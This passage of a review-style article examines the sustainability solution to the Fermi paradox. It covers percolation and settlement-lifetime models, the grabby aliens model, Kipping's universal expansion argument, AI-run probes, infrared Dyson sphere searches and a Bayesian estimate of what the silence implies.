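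These times differ by a factor of more than 400 because they assume different population growth on new colonies. If births never exceed deaths anywhere, the same number of people must spread over more and more worlds. Sustainability doesn't require this, since a new colony can grow until it fills its own planet and then stop, as in the version that gives 30 million years.

Wright and colleagues also criticize Newman and Sagan for treating the stars as fixed, which is a bad approximation over such long times, and for assuming that civilizations eventually outgrow settlement, another case of the monocultural fallacy. But Newman and Sagan were right that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of the settlement front, which is slower because a colony may need centuries or millennia before it can launch ships. As an example of such a delay, they described American space exploration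 as a distant descendant of Phoenician seafaring, by way of Carthage, Spain and the settlement of America. Wright and colleagues' model already allows for these delays by assuming 10,000 years between launches.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra later defended the sustainability solution on physical grounds, although Mullan had co-written the 2014 critique. They suggest that waste heat may make growth to Type I unsustainable, and that other civilizations may have chosen not to try or failed to survive it. They also cite Newman and Sagan's long settlement time. But they concede that a civilization with no population growth could divide itself among the stars at whatever pace it chose, which is most of what Wright and colleagues' argument requires.

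The energy needed for interstellar travel may be a better link between slow growth and slow settlement. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate by Stephen Ashworth for a ship that carries 10,000 people at 5 percent of the speed of light. The ship would have a mass of 10 million tonnes and need 6.9 × 10²⁴ joules, more than 11,000 years of humanity's present energy use. A civilization whose energy use had levelled off near ours could not spare that much.

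A civilization that stops growing could still power a slower ship. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a ship of the same mass traveling at the speed in Wright and colleagues' model would need 250,000 times less energy, or about 5 percent of what humanity uses in a year. But it would have to keep its passengers alive, or preserve embryos, for tens of thousands of years. If nobody can build such a ship, civilizations with modest energy supplies might stay at home. Wright and colleagues see no physical obstacle to building one, but nobody has tested a machine for nearly that long.

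### Colonies that stop expanding

In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) explained the silence without assuming that all colonies behave alike. He used percolation theory, which mathematicians developed to describe how liquids move through porous materials. In his model, ships can reach only nearby stars, and each new colony has a probability *P* of being one that founds others and otherwise never founds any.

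The outcome depends on whether *P* is above a critical value, which is set by how many neighbours each star has. Below that value, colonies that don't expand eventually surround all those that do, and settlement stops. Above it, settlement continues indefinitely but leaves empty pockets surrounded by non-expanding colonies. Earth could be in one of these pockets. Landis used a probability of one in three and argued for about five neighbours per star. Haqq-Misra and Baum cited his model as one way expansion might stall, and Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest that the colonies that stop expanding may be those that have become sustainable.

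Some colonies in this model expand and others don't, but none ever switches. Wiley tested whether that mattered by making two changes. In one simulation, colonies died after a fixed time, and each death at the edge opened a gap through which expansion could resume. In another, every colony had a 1 percent chance at each step of switching between expanding and not expanding. With the same one-in-three probability that had halted expansion before, settlers now reached every site. Deaths alone have this effect only if colonies live long enough to keep the whole civilization from dying out. Any chance of switching above zero is enough, given enough time.

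The pockets may also be too small. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a percolation model by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which the largest empty region was only about 30 light-years across. Hair and Hedman did not think this result supported Landis's explanation. Moving stars would also break up any pocket over time.

### Settlements that die out

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Wright, modeled a galaxy in which stars move, settlements don't last forever, and only some planetary systems are suitable for settling. They call this last assumption the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which settlers cannot live on a world that had seemed habitable.

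The early stages of their model support Wright and colleagues. The fastest stars would carry a settlement front across the galaxy in about 300 million years, even if ships added nothing to its speed. This order-of-magnitude estimate leaves out the galaxy's rotation, which they expect would help settlers spread. If every system were suitable, settlers would double as slowly as once every 270 million years only if their ships had a range below 0.07 light-years. If only one system in 10,000 were suitable, the same formula gives a limit of 7 light-years.

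Settling the galaxy once does not mean that it stays full. A settlement in this model ends when it can no longer launch ships, whether because of extinction, exhausted resources or a permanent loss of interest. If settlements last *L* years on average and need *T* years between successful launches, the fraction of suitable systems occupied at any time settles down to

*X* = 1 − *T*/*L*.

If *L* is ten times *T*, 90 percent of suitable systems are occupied. If *L* is shorter than *T*, settlements die before they can replace themselves and the galaxy empties. In between, it can hold a lasting population of settlers and still have many vacant systems. The chance that a suitable system has stayed vacant for *t* years is

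*e*^(−*tX*/*T*).

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied their settlement model to Earth, assuming ships with a range of 10 light-years and a speed of 1 percent of light speed. If 3 percent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, there is about a 10 percent chance that nobody has settled here in the past million years. Yet settlers would occupy roughly two-thirds of all suitable systems, according to the model's formulas.

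In the simulations, clusters of settled systems also survived under conditions where the formula predicts an empty galaxy. Where suitable systems happen to lie close together, neighbours can keep resettling one another as settlements die out. In one run, a few clusters of tens of systems persisted, while a typical system had an 89 percent chance of going a million years without settlers. Earth's isolation would be unsurprising if it lies outside such a cluster.

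These results support the collapse side of the sustainability solution more than the slow-growth side. Settlements can fail one by one, for any reason, without a collapse spreading across the galaxy. But Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose a one-million-year period because of how long their simulations ran, and the chance of staying vacant falls quickly over longer times. By their formula, a 10 percent chance over one million years becomes 1 percent over two million and one in 10 billion over ten million.

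Much therefore depends on how long traces of a settlement would last. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think the geological record would almost certainly not preserve a 10,000-year settlement from 4 billion years ago. Wright and colleagues had found it hard to imagine missing the remains of a settled Solar System, even if the settlers had died out. If traces last 100 million years, *T*/*X* must be at least 43 million years for Earth to have even a 10 percent chance of staying vacant that long. Either each settlement launches successfully only once in tens of millions of years, or settlements last barely long enough to replace themselves, so that nearly all suitable systems are empty. With a million years between launches, the average lifetime could exceed that interval by only about 2 percent. Clusters don't require lifetimes and launch intervals to match so closely, but nobody has simulated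 them over such long periods.

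## What does the silence tell us about expanding civilizations, quiet ones and our own future?

If a civilization can fill one galaxy, it may be able to reach others, so an explanation of the silence has to cover more than the Milky Way. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models expansion on this larger scale. It divides civilizations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold, and quiet ones, which fail at least one of these conditions. Both outcomes in the sustainability solution count as quiet, because a slow-growing civilization doesn't expand fast and one that collapses doesn't last long.

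### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues call the loud civilizations in their model "grabby". These civilizations appear at random, spread in every direction at the same constant speed until they meet one another, and prevent newcomers like us from appearing in the space they hold. The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and a power *n* that describes how their chance of appearing rises with time.

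The power comes from a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, in which life has to pass through *n* hard steps, each of which takes far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one step within a time *T* is roughly proportional to *T*, so the chance of completing all of them in sequence is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life.

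Earth's history gives a rough idea of the number of steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If *e* hard steps have occurred on Earth, the gaps before the first step and after the last should each average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The 0.4-billion-year gap suggests about 12 steps, and the 1.1-billion-year gap suggests about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value for *n* and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

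If advanced life must pass several hard steps to evolve, humanity looks early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some 2,000 times longer, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 percent of civilizations would arise as early as ours. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11 percent.

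Grabby civilizations would explain this early date. If they will soon occupy nearly all of space, any civilization that arises in empty space, as ours did, must do so before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations arise about once in a million galaxies and already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

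If expanding civilizations spread at close to the speed of light, we would not see them yet, because they would arrive soon after their light. Suppose that one started a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. At a third of light speed, it would be visible from Earth for 2 billion years before it got here. At 90 percent of light speed, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Most observers who could see a civilization expanding that fast would be in places it had already taken over. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer from our empty sky that expansion speeds below about a third of light speed are unlikely.

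### How rare expansion must be

In the model, each quiet civilization has a chance *p* of turning grabby. The model estimates how common grabby civilizations are from when we appeared and the fact that we see none, so a lower *p* means more quiet civilizations for each grabby one. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, *p* must be below about 1 in 10 million for us to expect even one other to be active in our galaxy now. For us to expect that even one other has ever existed here, *p* must be below about 1 in 10,000.

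The first of these limits would be less strict if slow-growing civilizations lasted longer, because it scales with their average lifetime. If they last 100 million years, *p* need only be below about 1 in 100,000.

The sustainability solution amounts to claiming that *p* is close to zero. If *p* is exactly zero, no expanding civilization sets a deadline for others to appear, and our early date needs another explanation. Perhaps flares or atmospheric loss make planets around small stars uninhabitable, though Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life can arise only by a path much like Earth's. Other possibilities are that there were few hard steps or that we are early by chance.

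If *p* is substantial, the deadline explains when we appeared, but quiet civilizations are very rare. With *p* at 1 in 10 and lifetimes of a million years, the expected number of other civilizations in our galaxy today is about one in a million. For there to be both a deadline and quiet neighbours, *p* must be tiny but not zero. Something would then have to stop nearly all of 10 million civilizations from expanding, which is close to the universal cause Hart demanded.

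Hanson and colleagues call such values of *p* "depressingly low" because humanity might go extinct or become permanently limited instead of becoming grabby. But a civilization that chooses slow growth also counts as quiet, so *p* could be low without civilizations dying out early.

### The dispute over our date

The most contested step in the model is treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization, although we are not grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres there, rather than the half metre you can jump on Earth. You can infer that gravity is weaker there even if you never jump.

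Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby, so *p* is above zero in their estimate of how common grabby civilizations are. A strict version of the sustainability solution denies that any civilization has such a chance, so the estimate cannot refute it. They can still object that this version doesn't explain why humanity appeared so early.

How much this matters depends on whether we are early. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps model in 2025. Without hard steps, the case that we are early is weaker, although Hanson and colleagues would still find us early if planets around small stars stay habitable for trillions of years. Their argument also compares when we appeared with when future civilizations will appear, as if we were picked at random from all civilizations.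 Philosophers disagree about when such reasoning is legitimate.

### Filling the universe

Kipping's paper extends Hart and Tipler's argument from our galaxy to the universe, using a simpler model that leaves out hard steps. In this model, galaxies occasionally launch a self-spreading wave, for example of self-replicating probes, and no new observers like us appear wherever the wave has passed. The model's only parameters are the rate at which galaxies launch waves, the speed of the waves and the earliest date at which they can start.

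If λ is the launch rate, the fraction of the universe that the waves have reached by now is

*f* = 1 − *e*^(−*k*λ),

where *k* depends on the speed and the starting date. Kipping considers waves that travel at a tenth of light speed and can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. They would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Raising the filled share from 50 to 99.9 percent takes only about ten times as many launches.

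The sustainability solution therefore requires restraint in other galaxies as well as in the Milky Way. If galaxies had produced an average of 1,000 civilizations each, and only one civilization in a billion had launched one of the slower waves of expansion, those waves would have filled half the universe.

But we could exist even in a mostly filled universe, in one of its gaps. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of them live in gaps, so we learn little about how full the rest of the universe is from finding ourselves in one. The self-indication assumption instead favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Kipping assumes that civilizations and waves become more common together, so the number of observers is proportional to λ*e*^(−*k*λ). This is highest when *k*λ = 1, which makes the universe 63 percent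 full.

That result would change if slow growth stopped civilizations from launching waves. More civilizations would then mean more observers, and self-indication would favour a crowded universe. Kipping thinks that a crowded universe conflicts with the silence, and takes this as tacit support for the waves. The two conflict only if we would have noticed the other civilizations, and slow-growing ones are hard to notice. Hanson and colleagues also point out that self-indication favours a low *p*. Self-indication therefore gives those who accept it a reason to think many quiet civilizations more likely than an empty galaxy, which the silence alone does not do.

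### Expansion that nobody sees

Grabby civilizations are visible by definition, but a civilization could expand without changing much. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, proposes that with artificial intelligence, such expansion would require few resources. A civilization crosses the paper's threshold when AI can run, repair and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little help from biological beings. It could then send out small probes carrying archives, instruments and perhaps genomes, as a backup against disaster.

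A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in two and a half seconds. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. A civilization whose energy use has stopped growing could easily run such a program, though it could not so easily send a ship full of settlers.

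Ivliev considers this compatible with the sustainability solution and suggests it may be the rational form of sustainable expansion. It also makes an empty sky weaker evidence that no civilizations are expanding. If the probes leave living planets alone, they set no deadline for civilizations like ours to appear, so they cannot explain why we appeared so early, as grabby civilizations would.

Ivliev nevertheless concludes that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach of us, since its probes should have arrived by now. Ivliev prefers this explanation because it requires no coordination or secrecy. The alternatives are that the probes are very sparse, that we have not detected them, or that every civilization refrains from sending them. But the paper also predicts that the probes would be small, inactive and hard to detect, and astronomers have searched very little of the Solar System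 for them. Until they search more, undetected probes explain the silence about as well as Ivliev's conclusion does.

### Where to look

Haqq-Misra and Baum also recommended looking for probes, one of three kinds of search for slow-growing or collapsed civilizations that their 2009 paper considers. Radio telescopes might pick up signals from a slow-growing civilization, from the survivors of a collapse, or from an automatic transmitter that outlasted its builders. Telescopes could also look for signs of life in the atmospheres of distant planets, such as oxygen together with methane. A collapse is more likely to end broadcasting than to change an atmosphere for long, so this method could find planets that have gone silent, though it cannot show that anyone intelligent lives there.

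They thought searching the Solar System might be the best option. Visible-light and radio searches could in principle find probes of about 10 metres or less, and finding one would be nearly conclusive evidence of alien technology, even if its makers no longer existed.

The searches that have produced the strongest limits look instead for waste heat from civilizations that collect large amounts of starlight. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, would absorb visible light and give off infrared. Warm dust does the same, so it can be mistaken for a Dyson sphere.

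Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) continued the infrared search that Wright and colleagues began in 2014, looking for swarms of starlight collectors in 129 nearby galaxies. They compared each galaxy's light in up to 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, with models of its stars, dust and central black hole, both with and without collectors. They also ran 1,419 tests, most with simulated waste heat added. The method could detect collectors that capture 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies that have stopped forming stars, and about 20 percent in dustier spirals.

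The light from all 129 galaxies can be explained without collectors. From this, Curtis and colleagues calculate with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. Dust around an active black hole can still be mistaken for collectors. In the galaxy M77, it can look like collectors that capture 18 percent of the starlight, and excluding the galaxy's centre from the analysis reduced the false signal only to 10 percent.

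Another recent search, Huang and colleagues' *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), covered about 20,000 galaxies and put the limit at 1.7 to 2.9 percent of starlight, depending on the collectors' temperature. Curtis and colleagues caution that these limits assume a typical brightness for the galaxies' stars instead of measuring it for each galaxy. The search also excluded galaxies whose infrared colours resemble those of active black holes or intense star formation, so it could have removed a real case.

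The most promising candidates for civilizations around individual stars are disappearing. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University, picked out seven small red stars with unexplained infrared light from a sample of about 5 million. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied these seven and three similar stars. The stars themselves looked ordinary, and those with spectra showed no sign of being young, which might have explained warm dust around them.

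In the project's next paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine two of the seven candidates. The infrared light came from distant galaxies that appear about 1 arcsecond from the stars, too close for the earlier infrared survey to separate them. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies may explain all seven, and Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found signs of such contamination in most of them.

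These results are evidence against civilizations that capture a large share of a galaxy's starlight. They provide little evidence about grabby aliens, because if a fast-expanding civilization had held a nearby galaxy for long, it would probably be here already. They also hardly affect Ivliev's proposal, since small probes produce almost no waste heat.

The results barely constrain slow-growing civilizations either. Curtis and colleagues calculate that an astronomer using their method in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, could detect humanity only after we captured roughly 15 to 100 times the Sun's output. If our energy use grew by 1 percent a year and nothing stopped it, we would reach that level in about 3,400 years. A civilization that levelled off near our present energy use would never reach it. Even if each of the thousand or so stars in the astronomer's field of view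 had a civilization like ours, their combined signal would be too weak by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

### Does the silence mean that we must live sustainably?

Haqq-Misra and Baum also suggest that if other civilizations are absent because fast growth is unsustainable, humanity may need to develop sustainably to avoid collapse. They accept that the silence does not prove this, but they argue that it makes this need more likely.

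Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let *N* be the claim that humanity must develop sustainably to avoid collapse, and *E* the silence. Suppose that we start out 50 percent confident in *N*, that the silence is certain if *N* is true, and that it is 80 percent likely otherwise. Then

*P*(*N* | *E*) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56.

Confidence in *N* rises only from 50 to 56 percent, and even that is probably too high. If *N* is true, the silence still isn't certain, because civilizations that live sustainably could settle the galaxy. If *N* is false, the silence may be more than 80 percent likely. We might be alone, or civilizations might grow safely until they fill their own planetary systems, or stop growing earlier because they have fewer children, without ever coming near collapse. If the silence is 95 percent likely without *N*, confidence rises to only 51 percent. Haqq-Misra and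 Baum are right that the silence supports *N*, but evidence from Earth, such as the calculations of waste heat, is a much better reason to worry about growth.

In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025) uses the sustainability solution to rethink ideas in the environmental humanities. Likavčan treats the technosphere, the worldwide network of human technology, as a temporary layer that must eventually merge with the biosphere to last. Advanced technology might then be almost impossible to tell from nature, which would help explain why we see none. Likavčan also finds sustainability too focused on human needs and prefers two ideas from astrobiology: habitability, a planet's ability to support life, and genesity, its ability to give rise to life.

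Likavčan presents the merging of technology and biosphere as speculation, but overstates the sustainability solution on which the idea builds. According to the abstract, that solution rules out colonizing solar systems and galaxies, but Haqq-Misra and Baum allowed for slow colonization and for galactic civilizations that later collapsed. Likavčan also reports a disagreement with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who thinks large structures such as Dyson spheres are a better route to sustainability than deliberately avoiding growth. A civilization that built them could be sustainable and still give off enough waste heat for infrared searches to detect.
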